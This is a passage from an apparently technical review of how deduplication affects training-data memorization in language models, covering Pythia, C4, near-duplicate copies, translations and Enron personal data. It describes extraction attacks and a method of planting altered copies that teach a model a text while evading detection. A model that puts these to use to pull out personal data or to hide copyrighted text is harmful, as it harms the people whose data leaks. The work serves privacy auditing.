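Carlini and colleagues (2022) prompted Lee and colleagues' models with passages grouped by how often each had occurred in the original C4. The original model completed 3.6% of passages with fewer than 35 copies, and the model trained without repeated passages completed 1.2%. Deduplication helped for passages with up to about 100 copies but made no difference above that. Passages that had occurred at least 408 times were significantly easier to extract from the deduplicated models than passages with fewer copies.

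Carlini and colleagues suspect that deduplication missed some copies, as any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text will. A tool that misses 5% of copies would leave about 20 out of 400, but on average less than one out of 10. The most repeated text may also be easy to predict, and comparing these three models can't separate the effect of predictability from that of memorization.

This result is compatible with the large average reductions Lee and colleagues found. Passages with hundreds of copies are a small share of distinct repeated passages, so an average over duplicated text can fall sharply even if the most repeated passages remain easy to extract.

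Deduplication also did little to stop models from memorizing some texts from very few copies. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) measures how much more accurately models predict a text if they trained on it than if they did not. It compares the original C4 with the version without near-duplicate documents and finds that the texts with the highest scores were mostly unaffected.

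These texts probably had few duplicates to begin with. If a text has many copies, a model that misses one copy will usually train on another, so the two groups of models predict the text about equally well and it gets a low score. The researchers also found near-duplicates in the deduplicated corpus, mostly among low-scoring texts, and they describe the criterion used to match duplicates as relatively conservative.

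### Almost no reduction on the Pile

In an early comparison, Carlini and colleagues tested OPT, a family of models that Meta trained on a deduplicated corpus overlapping with the Pile. The 66-billion-parameter OPT model completed a smaller share of Pile passages than the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo model, which had trained on the full Pile. They could not tell whether deduplication or the change of data was responsible, because Meta had also left out parts of the Pile and added other text, so OPT may never have seen some of the test passages.

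The Pythia models allow a closer comparison. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (*Pythia*, 2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the original Pile and then on a version from which MinHash had removed near-duplicate documents, with a similarity threshold of 0.87. This cut the corpus by 38%, from 334 billion tokens to 207 billion. Lee and colleagues had cut only about 2% of C4's tokens by removing duplicate documents, and about 7% by removing repeated passages.

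Despite this much larger cut, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) found in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* that the deduplicated models memorized only slightly less. They prompted each model with the first 32 tokens of its training sequences and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 32. The standard 12-billion-parameter model reproduced the next 32 tokens exactly for 1.62% of its sequences.

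Each model was tested on its own training data, which makes the small improvement even less impressive. Removing duplicates also removes many of the most easily memorized passages from the test, so the share of memorized passages should fall somewhat even if the model memorizes the remaining ones as well as before.

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) simulated an attacker without access to the training data. They prompted each model with random five-token strings from Wikipedia, generated a billion tokens, and looked for 50-token passages copied from existing text. They ignored repetitive output such as whitespace and lists of numbers.

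| Model | Share of output copied | Distinct 50-token passages found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.453% | 811,384 | 4,366,732 |
| Pythia 1.4B, deduplicated | 0.578% | 837,582 | 4,147,688 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.548% | 1,281,172 | 6,762,021 |
| Pythia 6.9B, deduplicated | 0.596% | 1,313,758 | 6,761,831 |

The smaller deduplicated model copied 28% more often, and the larger one 9% more often. They also produced 2% to 3% more distinct passages. Nasr and colleagues emphasize that total extractable text fell slightly, but they extrapolated this total from how often new passages were still appearing at the end of the test.

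The estimated total fell by 5% for the smaller model and by only 190 passages out of 6.8 million for the larger one. Both differences are tiny compared with the method's uncertainty. When the researchers generated 500 times as much text from the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model, they found nearly ten times as many passages as the method had predicted. The safest reading is that deduplication made no clear difference to the total.

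The rates in this table are not comparable with those for C4. Lee and colleagues found that over 5% of the tokens generated by the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model were part of 50-token matches with the Pile. Nasr and colleagues, who used different prompts and left out repetitive text, found 0.16% for the same model. Either choice can change the rate considerably, so comparisons between models are much more reliable within a study than across studies.

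### Attackers who combine prompts and models

Most of these tests give an attacker one model and one way of prompting it. Real attackers can try again with a different prompt, or with another model trained on the same corpus. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2025) measured how much these extra attempts help. It tried to extract 50 tokens from the middle of each of 100,000 sequences in Pythia's training data, varying the length of the prompt, the size of the model and the checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training). A passage counted as extracted if any combination produced it.

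Some passages were extracted only with shorter prompts, smaller models or earlier checkpoints, even though each of these made the attack weaker on average. Using several checkpoints raised the extraction rate by up to 1.5 times over a single checkpoint. Combining two kinds of variation raised it to two or three times the rate of the basic attack, which used one prompt length and one model. With a limited computing budget, several attacks on smaller models could also extract more than a single attack on the largest model.

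In a separate test on 2,000 personal details from the Pile, the best single attack recovered 22%, compared with 31% when the researchers combined model sizes and 33% when they combined checkpoints.

Deduplication lowered the extraction rates, but combining attacks still raised them substantially. According to the 2024 version of *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks*, the full combined attack on the deduplicated models extracted as much as the best single attack on the standard models. A developer who deduplicates a corpus and then releases many models trained on it may therefore lose much of the benefit.

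These are discoverable extraction rates, so they are closer to what an auditor would measure than to what an outsider could extract. Trying many combinations also gives a model more chances to complete predictable text that it has not memorized. More and colleagues argue that repeated prompting cannot make every passage extractable, but a matched control would show how much of the increase comes from such text.

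### The extra passes

One possible reason for Pythia's poor results is that the deduplicated models saw each remaining document more often. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues trained every model on about 300 billion tokens, regardless of the size of its corpus. The standard models therefore made about $300/334 = 0.90$ of a pass over the Pile, while the deduplicated models made about $300/207 = 1.45$ passes over the smaller version. If deduplication left exactly one copy of each document, the average number of exposures changed as follows:

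| Copies in the original Pile | Exposures, standard models | Exposures, deduplicated models | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.45 | +61% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.45 | −19% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 1.45 | −68% |
| 10 | 9.0 | 1.45 | −84% |
| 100 | 90 | 1.45 | −98% |

Deduplication still helped documents with many copies greatly, but it helped those with two copies little and left unique documents more exposed. Kandpal and colleagues found that models regenerated text three times as often when the number of passes doubled. If the same relationship held here, 61% more exposure would make a model regenerate unique text about twice as often.

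Biderman and colleagues suggest that the extra half pass may have offset the benefits of deduplication. The extra half pass could also help explain why Nasr and colleagues found higher rates of copying in the deduplicated models. In a separate test on models trained on parts of C4, they could extract a larger share of the training data from models trained for more passes over it.

The same problem affects the results of More and colleagues. Their default checkpoint comes after 140,000 updates, when a deduplicated model has made about 1.4 passes over its training data. Their comparison may therefore understate how much deduplication would help if the number of passes stayed the same.

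The extra half pass may also have had less effect than an ordinary repeat. Pythia's training software joined documents and cut the result into sequences of 2,049 tokens. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) points out that the second pass contained the same documents but not necessarily the same sequences. A passage that began a sequence in the first pass could therefore fall in the middle of one in the second. This could affect the results of a test that prompts only with the start of each sequence, because models can recall text much better from some positions than from others.

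#### How much the extra passes explain

In Lee and colleagues' table, the deduplicated models after two passes over their training data still copy much less than the original model after one, a bigger disadvantage in passes than in Pythia. Without a prompt, copying falls from 1.93% to 0.26% when near-duplicate documents are removed and to 0.17% when repeated passages are removed, reductions of about 7-fold and 11-fold. With prompts from duplicated text, the reductions are about 11-fold and 8-fold.

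Extra passes are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for Pythia's results, unless they matter much more on the Pile than on C4. They could have hidden a modest benefit from deduplication, but probably not a tenfold one.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) found some evidence of a modest benefit in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* They tested the deduplicated Pythia models after about one pass, which removes most of the extra exposure, and membership inference worked less well than on the standard models. Their best attack on the deduplicated 12-billion-parameter model reached an AUC of only 0.558 on a sample from the whole Pile. In models trained on parts of C4, AUC rose steadily with the number of passes. But membership inference measures a much weaker form of memorization than recitation, so these results can't show how much less text the models would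 have copied after one pass.

### What the large reductions have in common

Nasr and colleagues attribute Pythia's results to coarse deduplication. MinHash does not remove passages repeated across otherwise different documents, such as the licences and shared blocks of code in the Pile's large GitHub collection.

This explanation is compatible with Lee and colleagues' results, even though they also got a large reduction by removing only near-duplicate documents. C4's makers had already removed repeated paragraphs, so the model trained without near-duplicate documents had benefited from both kinds of deduplication, while the deduplicated Pythia models had benefited from only one.

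| Comparison | Removal of repeated passages | Passes, original and deduplicated | Change in copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 without near-duplicate documents | Repeated paragraphs, in both versions | 2 and 2 | 6 times less |
| C4 without repeated passages | Repeated paragraphs in both versions, then repeated 50-token passages in one | 2 and 2 | 9 times less, or 21 times fewer long strings |
| Pythia | None in the deduplication step | 0.9 and 1.45 | Slightly less in one test, 9% to 28% more in another |

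The kind of duplicate may also matter. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues note that the Pile deliberately repeats some of its sources. Removing these repeats can shrink the corpus a lot with little effect on memorization, because a document that goes from two copies to one has only 19% fewer exposures in Pythia. In C4, a few templates and advertisements had thousands of copies each. Removing them took out little text but much of what the original model was copying. The share of a corpus that deduplication removes is therefore a poor guide to how much safer the model will be.

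These comparisons do not show how much each difference contributed, because C4 and the Pile contain different text and the studies used different models and tests. A cleaner experiment would take one corpus, remove duplicate documents from one copy and duplicate passages from another, and train models on both copies and the original for the same number of epochs.

Until such results are available, a developer who wants a large reduction should remove repeated passages as well as near-duplicate documents, and should not make more passes just because the corpus is smaller. If deduplication removes a third of the corpus, the developer can train on a third fewer tokens or replace the removed text with new text. To match the standard models' 0.9 of a pass, a model trained on the deduplicated Pile would stop after about 186 billion tokens.

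Anyone using a deduplicated Pythia model can compare a checkpoint from around update 99,000, where the first pass through the training data ends, with later ones. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, was still falling at that point, so the checkpoint will not behave exactly like a model whose training was planned to end after one pass.

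## Edited, reformatted and translated copies that deduplication misses

A corpus can contain many copies of a text even after its builders remove near-duplicate documents and repeated passages. A few changed words can break a repeated passage into pieces too short to match, and a scanned or translated version may share very little wording with the original. The effect of these copies depends on what a model learns about a text from inexact versions of it.

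### How much an edited copy adds to memorization

In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) used canaries to measure the effect of edited copies. They had Llama 2 write 200 passages of 100 tokens each and planted a random half of them in a collection of 100 public-domain books. Each planted canary occurred once in its original form and nine times in edited form. They then trained existing models on the books for one pass and calculated the AUC for telling the planted canaries from the unplanted ones.

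For comparison, they repeated the training with one to ten exact copies of each canary. Suppose an original and its nine edited versions give the same AUC as $\nu$ exact copies. The exact duplicate equivalent of one edited version is then

$$\rho = \frac{\nu - 1}{9}$$

The 1 accounts for the original, which was always present. An edited copy adds as much to memorization as an exact copy if ρ is 1, and nothing if ρ is 0. In one run with 10 of the 100 tokens replaced, the AUC matched that of 6.36 exact copies, so ρ was (6.36 − 1)/9, or 0.60. The table gives averages over five runs for GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters.

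| Tokens replaced, out of 100 | AUC | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.964 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.956 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.943 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.923 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.875 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.751 | 0.19 |
| 75 | 0.676 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.612 | 0 |

The AUC in the last row is above 0.5 because the model still saw the original once.

Three other small models from Google, Microsoft and Meta gave similar results. Across the four models, ρ ranged from 0.60 to 0.65 with 10 tokens replaced and from 0.13 to 0.19 with 50 replaced. Two copies with a tenth of their tokens changed therefore add more to memorization than one exact copy.

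#### Insertions, cuts and changes of order

Inserting extra tokens into a passage reduced memorization less than replacing tokens did. Shilov and colleagues split each canary into 20-token pieces and put random tokens between them. With one random token between pieces, ρ was 0.83, and with ten it was 0.70. When they scattered the pieces separately through the training data, ρ fell to 0.48. The model had therefore learned to connect the pieces across the gaps, in addition to learning each piece. With a random token after every token of the canary, ρ was still 0.21.

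Removing tokens from the start or end of a copy reduced memorization less than removing the same number from throughout it. When the researchers removed 20 evenly spread tokens, no stretch of more than four tokens remained intact, but ρ was still 0.38.

Reordering tokens lowered ρ more. When a tenth of all token pairs had swapped their relative order, ρ dropped to about 0.53. Further shuffling had less effect. With the canary cut into 10-token pieces and half of all pairs out of order, ρ was 0.44, compared with 0.31 when the same pieces were scattered separately.

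#### Paraphrases

The researchers asked three language models to paraphrase the canaries, to test whether models also combine versions that have the same meaning but different wording. The table shows how many of the 97 four-token sequences in a 100-token passage survived paraphrasing on average.

| Model that wrote the paraphrases | Four-token sequences kept | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.7 | 0.13 |
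| Mistral 7B | 15.5 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 29.4 | 0.34 |

Paraphrases that kept more of the original wording contributed more to memorization. Copies with 15 tokens replaced at random, which often made them nonsensical, had a ρ of 0.43, higher than any paraphrase.

Meaning had some effect. The replacements in the first table were plausible words suggested by another model. With 10 tokens replaced, ρ was 0.65 for plausible words and 0.54 for random ones. But replacing 15 tokens with plausible words gave a slightly lower ρ, 0.52. Shilov and colleagues conclude that models mainly memorize particular tokens and the connections between them, and that shared meaning plays a limited part.

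### An edited copy that both standard methods miss

Replacing every tenth token in a 100-token passage, from the fifth to the ninety-fifth, leaves the two versions with no shared stretch longer than nine tokens, so a search for repeated 50-token passages won't connect them. Replacing only the 34th and 67th tokens would also defeat this search, because the longest shared stretch would be 33 tokens.

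MinHash also fails on the version with ten replacements. If each token is a word and no five-word sequence recurs, each version has 96 five-word sequences. Each replacement changes five of them, which leaves 46 in common:

$$J = \frac{46}{96 + 50} \approx 0.32$$

MinHash with 20 bands of 13 hashes would have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of selecting this pair for comparison. Lowering the threshold enough to catch the pair would also match many documents that only use similar phrases. The pair's similarity would be zero if it were measured with 13-word sequences, which some dataset builders use.

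Shilov and colleagues found that spacing the changes evenly made little difference to memorization, so each copy of this kind should still have a ρ of about 0.6. Nine of them would add about as much to memorization as five or six exact copies, and neither method would remove any of the nine.

### Edited copies in a deduplicated corpus

To find out how common such copies are, Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, an open corpus of 627 billion tokens. Its makers had already removed documents with a similarity above 0.8, which cut the data almost in half. Shilov and colleagues picked 100 passages, each 100 tokens long, that still appeared word for word about 1,000 times each. They then looked for near-duplicates of these passages and counted how many tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other.

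On average, each passage had about 3,000 near-duplicates within 10 edits, in addition to the 1,000 exact copies. Within 50 edits it had more than 20,000. These estimates come from a scan of 5% of the corpus. Many of the near-duplicates were templated text, such as Wikipedia articles about French communes that differ only in the name and a few facts. Others were software licences with small differences in formatting, or nearly identical excerpts from books.

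The researchers also planted some of these real near-duplicates in training data. They measured a ρ of 0.71 for versions within 10 edits of the original, 0.67 for versions with 21 to 30 edits, and 0.32 for versions with 41 to 50. These values are higher than those for artificial copies with the same number of replacements, probably because edits in real text tend to cluster. For example, a commune's name and population may change while whole sentences around them stay the same.

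Removing repeated 50-token passages would eliminate many of the closest copies but leave about 2,500 near-duplicates per passage within 20 edits, and about 6,000 within 30. If each of the 2,500 had a ρ of only 0.3, together they would increase memorization as much as 750 exact copies would. This assumes that the effects keep adding up, which the researchers tested with only nine edited copies at a time.

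The counts of near-duplicates left after deduplication may also be too high. Shilov and colleagues counted a near-duplicate as removed only if it shared 50 tokens with the chosen passage. But two near-duplicates, such as two articles about French communes, could share 50 tokens with each other, and a real deduplication run would then remove that text from one of them. The chosen passages were also unusually common, so a typical paragraph would have far fewer near-duplicates, although more than 700,000 passages in SlimPajama occur at least 1,000 times.

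### How far the values of ρ apply

The models in these experiments had at most about 2.7 billion parameters, and the researchers continued training existing models instead of starting from scratch. The books contained only 8.8 million tokens, so a run took about 2,150 updates. All ten versions of a canary were in the same book. In a real training run, copies may be thousands of updates apart, which gives the model more time to forget one version before it trains on the next.

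Because ρ compares edited copies with exact copies under the same conditions, some of these differences should cancel out. The value of ρ changed little when Shilov and colleagues varied the learning rate or the membership inference score, and it was similar in GPT-Neo models with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. They caution that larger models trained from scratch might rely more on meaning.

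The values of ρ are also specific to membership inference. In a separate test, the researchers gave the 2.7-billion-parameter model the first half of each canary and scored how closely its continuation matched the second half, with 1 for a perfect match. The average score was 0.11 after one exact copy and 0.34 after ten. It was 0.20 after one exact copy and nine copies with 10 tokens replaced in each, so the nine edited copies raised the score only about two fifths as much as nine more exact copies did. Even after ten exact copies, the model recited only 5 of the 100 canaries perfectly. Developers who want to prevent recitation therefore can't assume that ρ translates directly into the number of passages a model will recite.

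### Text that models complete after its removal

Another way to measure the effect of the remaining copies is to delete a passage from the corpus, train a new model and test whether it can still complete the passage. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. When they prompted it with the first 25 tokens of every training document, it produced the next 25 exactly in 151,598 cases.

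The researchers deleted every exact copy of these 50-token passages and trained a new model from scratch on what remained. The new model still completed about 40% of the passages. They then used a much stricter filter that deleted any 50-token stretch sharing even five consecutive tokens with one of the passages. A model trained on this version still completed about 1%. The results were similar for other model sizes, from about 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

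To see why so many passages survived exact deletion, Liu and colleagues picked a few at random and searched the original data for similar text. They found near-duplicates of every one. Other passages, such as a list that continued in Roman numerals, were predictable without any copy in the data. These made up a larger share of the remainder as the filter became stricter. Since they searched for only a few passages, it isn't clear how much of the 40% comes from near-duplicates and how much from predictable text.

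Deleting every five-token match is practical for a fixed list of passages but not for a whole corpus, because ordinary phrases are often that long.

#### Copies made to avoid detection

Liu and colleagues also tested whether someone could deliberately teach a model a text without including any long stretch of it in the training data. They took three recent texts of about 250 tokens each, including part of a news article, and made up to 2,000 altered versions of each. They trained existing models with 0.5 billion to 9 billion parameters on these versions.

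Even the smallest model learned to complete its target text exactly from versions in which random tokens replaced about half of the original ones, because each version was missing different tokens. This is consistent with the low but positive ρ that Shilov and colleagues measured for such copies. If ρ is 0.15, 1,000 versions would add as much memorization as 150 exact copies.

Randomly switching letters between upper and lower case also worked in many cases. A reader can still recognize "THIS Is A stRing", but a tokenizer splits it into completely different tokens from "This is a string". Converting text to lowercase before comparing it can defeat this trick. Splitting the text into pieces surrounded by random tokens mostly failed when the pieces were 25 tokens long, and worked with only some models when they were 100 tokens long.

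The success of random replacement also supports the earlier point that near-duplicates weaken the goldfish loss.

### The same content in another format

Text extraction software can produce quite different text from a web page, a PDF and a scanned printout of the same report, even if nobody has edited the report.

A PDF file contains instructions for drawing a page, such as where to place each character, but often doesn't record the order in which a person would read them. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025) describes the problems this caused in building a 3-trillion-token corpus from PDFs. Extraction software could put text in the wrong order or break words apart. Tables often lost their headers or had misaligned columns, and charts left behind loose numbers and axis labels. Models that processed an image of the page handled reading order and tables better, but they sometimes invented names,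 tables or whole pages.

To save computation, Hugging Face used such a model only for PDFs that seemed to need it, mostly scans, and extracted text from the rest with a different program. A scanned copy and a digital copy of the same report would therefore usually pass through different software.

Exact deduplication can also miss copies of web pages. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) compared documents in large corpora by hashing their full text. The English corpora C4 and mC4-en both come from Common Crawl, and the crawls used for mC4-en include those used for C4. Because mC4-en is about 10 times larger, C4's documents would make up about a tenth of it if they all appeared there unchanged, but they made up only 0.04%. *What's In My Big Data?* suggests that formatting differences explain the gap. If so, a developer who combines two cleaned versions of the same crawl and removes only identical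 documents would keep nearly every page twice.

#### Scanning errors

Suppose a corpus contains a clean digital copy of a long document and a scanned copy in which software has misread 2% of the words at random. A five-word sequence survives only if all five words are correct, which has a probability of $0.98^5$, or about 0.904. The similarity of the two copies is then

$$J = \frac{0.904}{2 - 0.904} \approx 0.82$$

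At 5% wrong words, the same calculation gives 0.63. The table shows how often MinHash would select the pair for comparison under each of two settings from published pipelines, assuming five-word sequences.

| Scanning errors | Similarity | 20 bands of 13 | 26 bands of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of words in one copy | 0.91 | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2% of words in one copy | 0.82 | 82% | 96% |
| 5% of words in one copy | 0.63 | 5% | 15% |
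| 2% of words in each of two scans | 0.69 | 15% | 36% |

A small change in scan quality can therefore determine whether the method works. Two scans of the same book are much harder to match than a scan and a clean copy, because each scan has its own errors. A builder who then checks candidates against a similarity threshold of 0.8 would reject even the pairs that MinHash selected in the last two rows.

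Scanning errors interfere less with a search for repeated passages, because random errors are unevenly spaced and leave some long stretches untouched. If 50 tokens are about 25 words, error-free stretches at least that long would contain 89% of the words in a scan with errors in 2% of its words, and 61% in a scan with errors in 5%. With a minimum of 500 bytes, as in the Olmo 3 recipe, these shares fall to about 51% and 8%. Dataset builders with many scanned documents therefore have good reason to use the shorter minimum, but they must first remove differences in layout.

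#### Line breaks, markup, tables and notebooks

Layout differences are usually easier to fix than scanning errors, because software can remove many of them before it compares texts.

| Difference | How it affects matching | What can be done before comparing |
|---|---|---|
| One copy keeps a line break at the end of each printed line | Shared token sequences end after a dozen or so words | Join the lines |
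| Words split by hyphens at line ends | Each split changes at least five five-word sequences | Rejoin the words |
| Markdown, HTML or LaTeX codes in one copy | Codes interrupt sentences, and formulas may not match at all | Remove the codes and convert formulas to one notation |
| A table read by row in one copy and by column in the other | All the same cells, but hardly any shared sequences | Compare the cells without regard to order |
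| Code in a notebook file and in an ordinary script | Quotation marks and line-break codes surround every line in the notebook file | Extract the code from the notebook |

Many data scientists publish their work as notebooks, which are files that combine code, notes and results. If a developer trains a model on the raw file, its code may not share a 50-token passage with the same code in a script. The model would probably still combine the two copies when memorizing the code. In the insertion experiment, adding ten random tokens after every 20 left a ρ of 0.70, and a notebook's formatting codes are much more regular than random tokens. This is an inference, because Shilov and colleagues did not test notebooks.

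Reading a table's cells in a different order resembles the shuffling experiment, in which changes of order greatly reduced ρ, so it should weaken verbatim memorization more than adding markup does. The contents of each cell don't change, so a phone number in a staff list is the same in both versions.

#### Overlap between PDFs and web pages

Idahl and colleagues measured how often documents from German university websites matched documents in other corpora. They used MinHash with five-word sequences and counted every candidate pair, without checking whether it was a true duplicate.

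| Documents from university websites | Matched German web pages | Matched German PDFs |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages, all languages | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Web pages, German only | 11.3% | 0.4% |
| PDFs, all languages | 1.6% | 8.1% |
| PDFs, German only | 3.1% | 15.6% |

Matches between formats were much rarer than matches within one format. This could mean that universities seldom publish the same text as both a web page and a PDF, or that MinHash often fails to match the two versions. Telling which would require running the software on documents known to exist in both formats and counting how many pairs it finds. The search found a possible match among web pages for 3.1% of German PDFs, but the share that really has a copy there could be higher.

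The same project shows that comparing files byte for byte misses duplicates even within one format. After removing byte-identical PDFs, Idahl and colleagues extracted text from 13.0 million of the remaining files and found that 2.4 million of them contained exactly the same text as another file. PDFs can differ internally, for example in the date they were saved, and still print identically. The researchers used the same text recognition model for every PDF, which helped identical pages produce identical text.

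### Translations

A translated copy shares names, numbers, web addresses and perhaps some code with the original, but hardly any five-word sequences, so MinHash and searches for repeated passages are unlikely to match them. Embeddings from a multilingual model might match them, but choosing a threshold poses the same problems as in other semantic deduplication.

Translated pages are common enough on the web for researchers to collect them on a large scale. *CCAligned* (2019) searched 68 Common Crawl snapshots for pages that were translations of each other. Removing repeated web addresses reduced the snapshots from 169.4 billion documents to 29.6 billion. This step generally leaves translations in place, because the English and French versions of a page usually have different addresses.

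The paraphrase results suggest that a translation would add very little to a model's memory of the original wording, because the two share so few tokens. They don't show whether a model could learn a fact in one language and output it in another, because Shilov and colleagues didn't train on translations and the biographies described below were paraphrased in the same language. An auditor checking whether a model reveals a private or dangerous detail should therefore ask for it in every language the corpus covers, since a model that fails to reproduce an English document may still have learned its content from a German version.

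### Why facts can survive rewording

Shilov and colleagues measured how well a model memorized the exact wording of a passage. Wei and colleagues also tested memorization of facts. They trained the Hubble models on data that included planted texts, each repeated a random number of times. Some of these texts were biographies of fictional people, with details such as a birthplace, a university and an email address.

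In most of the models, the copies of each biography were identical. Wei and colleagues also trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, using a different paraphrase for every copy. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and software checked that each one still contained every detail.

In the easiest test, an attacker knew everything in a biography except one detail and had to choose it from a list. At high copy counts, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on exact copies gave the right answer every time, and the one trained on paraphrases did so 89% of the time. But when the attacker knew only the person's name, the model trained on paraphrases was right more often than the one trained on exact copies at high copy counts. The smaller model trained on paraphrases did not reveal the details when it had to generate them instead of choosing from a list.

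A likely explanation is that exact copies always put a detail in the same context. A model can learn to name a person's university after a particular sentence about their birthplace, but someone who doesn't have that sentence would struggle to extract the university. Paraphrases vary the context while keeping the person's name and the detail together, so the model learns to connect the two directly. Rewording a corpus to prevent verbatim copying could therefore make some personal details easier to extract.

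This is compatible with the low ρ for paraphrases. The paraphrased biographies repeated each email address exactly, even though the sentences around it changed. A model could learn the address from those repeated tokens while learning much less about any one version of the full text. The same could happen with two differently worded pages about Dr Keller's new surgery that both contain "Mill Lane".

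#### Exact wording in Hubble

Other results from Hubble show that memorization can depend strongly on wording. Wei and colleagues planted in the training data only one sentence from each pair with nearly the same words or meaning. With as few as four copies, the models began to give the planted sentence a higher probability than its partner.

The researchers also planted paraphrased questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Models trained on them did no better than guessing on the original questions. This result may have differed from the one for biographies because the answers in this test were option letters, which have no lasting connection to the subject of a question the way an email address does to a name.

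Wei and colleagues found a similar effect with WinoGrande, a test in which the model chooses which of two words fills a gap. In a made-up example, "Anna lent Beth the ladder because ___ had a roof to mend", the answer is Beth. They planted some questions as completed sentences and others as multiple-choice questions, then tested the models on each question in the format they had not seen.

The models did worse on questions planted in one format and tested in another than on questions they had never seen. When questions were planted as multiple choice and tested as sentences, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose. The models also did worse on partner questions with a small change that reversed the answer, such as "because ___ had no use for it". They had apparently memorized particular word sequences without learning how to solve the problem.

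A reformatted benchmark question in the training data therefore doesn't necessarily raise a model's score. Removing it is still safer, since these tests covered only a few formats and models with at most 8 billion parameters. A high score in one format and a low score in another can also be a sign of memorization.

#### The same words in a different arrangement

Fill-in-the-middle training can show what happens when copies of a text have the same wording in a different order. Von Arx and Dieudonné trained a model on copies of book excerpts, moving a different section to the end of each copy. They trained another model on the same excerpts in the ordinary way, then prompted both with 100 tokens and calculated the probability of the next 32.

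Across all copy counts, the ordinary model gave a probability of at least 0.1% to 3,279 of the continuations, compared with 2,230 for the fill-in-the-middle model. But the fill-in-the-middle model did slightly better on partial matches. The correct token was among its 40 most probable choices 87.1% of the time, versus 86.2% for the ordinary model. The longer the continuation, the more copies the fill-in-the-middle model needed to match the ordinary model.

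Identical copies seem to concentrate probability on a few long continuations, while varied arrangements spread it over more fragments. As with the paraphrased biographies, variation weakened exact reproduction but left information that a different test could detect. The differences on partial matches were small, however, and von Arx and Dieudonné couldn't tell exactly which section of an excerpt the model was trained to predict in each copy.

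When the fill-in-the-middle model received text from both sides of a gap, replacing the text before the gap with an unrelated passage reduced recall much more than replacing the text after it. An auditor testing such a model should therefore include prompts with the correct preceding text, even if the model was trained to use both sides.

### Searching for the copies that remain

A developer can include near-duplicates in an estimate of how often a model will see a passage. If a passage has $N$ exact copies and several near-duplicates with equivalents $\rho_1, \rho_2$ and so on, its effective copy count is roughly

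$$N_{\text{eff}} = N + \rho_1 + \rho_2 + \cdots$$

One exact copy and ten near-duplicates with a tenth of their tokens changed would count as about 7.5 copies. A passage that seems to occur only once could therefore exceed a limit of four exposures before the developer repeats any data. The estimate is most useful for membership inference, where ρ was measured. It ignores how far apart the copies are in training.

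Finding near-duplicates takes much more computation than removing exact copies. Shilov and colleagues searched 5% of SlimPajama for near-duplicates of 300 passages. To save time, they counted edits only where a stretch of text shared at least 50 tokens, in any order, with one of the passages. The search still took 96 hours on 80 processors. At that rate, searching the full corpus for the same 300 passages would take about 150,000 processor hours.

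For most corpora, it therefore makes sense to limit this search to texts that would do serious harm if leaked, such as confidential letters or licensed books. A builder can first use a faster search to find documents that share a title, a name or several short phrases with the text, then count edits only in those documents. A publication number or title can link a report's web page to its PDF even if the extracted texts barely match. To find translated pages, the builder can look for web addresses that differ only in a language code, such as "/en/" and "/de/", and compare the names and numbers on both pages.

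## Whether deduplication protects personal data

Deduplication removes repeated text, but a person's details can repeat even when the text around them doesn't. If a corpus contains a thousand different emails that an employee ended with her address, it contains the address a thousand times. Removing duplicate documents would leave all of these copies in place. Removing repeated 50-token passages would also leave them unless enough of the surrounding text repeats too, because the address is only a few tokens long.

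Deduplication helps when personal details recur because a whole page was duplicated. If a crawler saved the same staff directory 40 times, keeping one copy removes 39 occurrences of every phone number in it. To judge how well deduplication protects people, a developer therefore has to count how often their details appear as well as how many copies of each document there are.

### Real addresses from the Enron emails

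In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) counted how often 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers from the Enron archive occur in the Pile. They tested seven models trained on the Pile, with 70 million to 6 billion parameters. In each of 63 runs, they gave one model 5,000 prompts and searched its output for these contact details. The prompts were blank email headers, sentences such as "please send an email to", or the first twelve words of real training emails.

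| Occurrences in the training data | Email addresses | Recovered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,806 | 3 | 0.2% |
| 2–3 | 23,173 | 76 | 0.3% |
| 4–5 | 15,864 | 49 | 0.3% |
| 6–13 | 28,192 | 189 | 0.7% |
| 14–49 | 13,232 | 335 | 2.5% |
| 50 or more | 4,422 | 1,191 | 26.9% |

The share stayed below 1% up to 13 occurrences and then rose steeply. Phone numbers followed a similar pattern, from 1.4% for those that occurred once to 26.3% for those that occurred at least 46 times. Only about 2% of the email addresses occurred once, partly because a signature recurs in every message its owner sends and in every reply that quotes those messages.

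These results pool all 63 runs, so an address counts as recovered if any model produced it in any run. Even the most successful combination of model and prompts recovered an average of only 413 addresses per run, about 0.5% of the total, compared with 1,843 across all runs.

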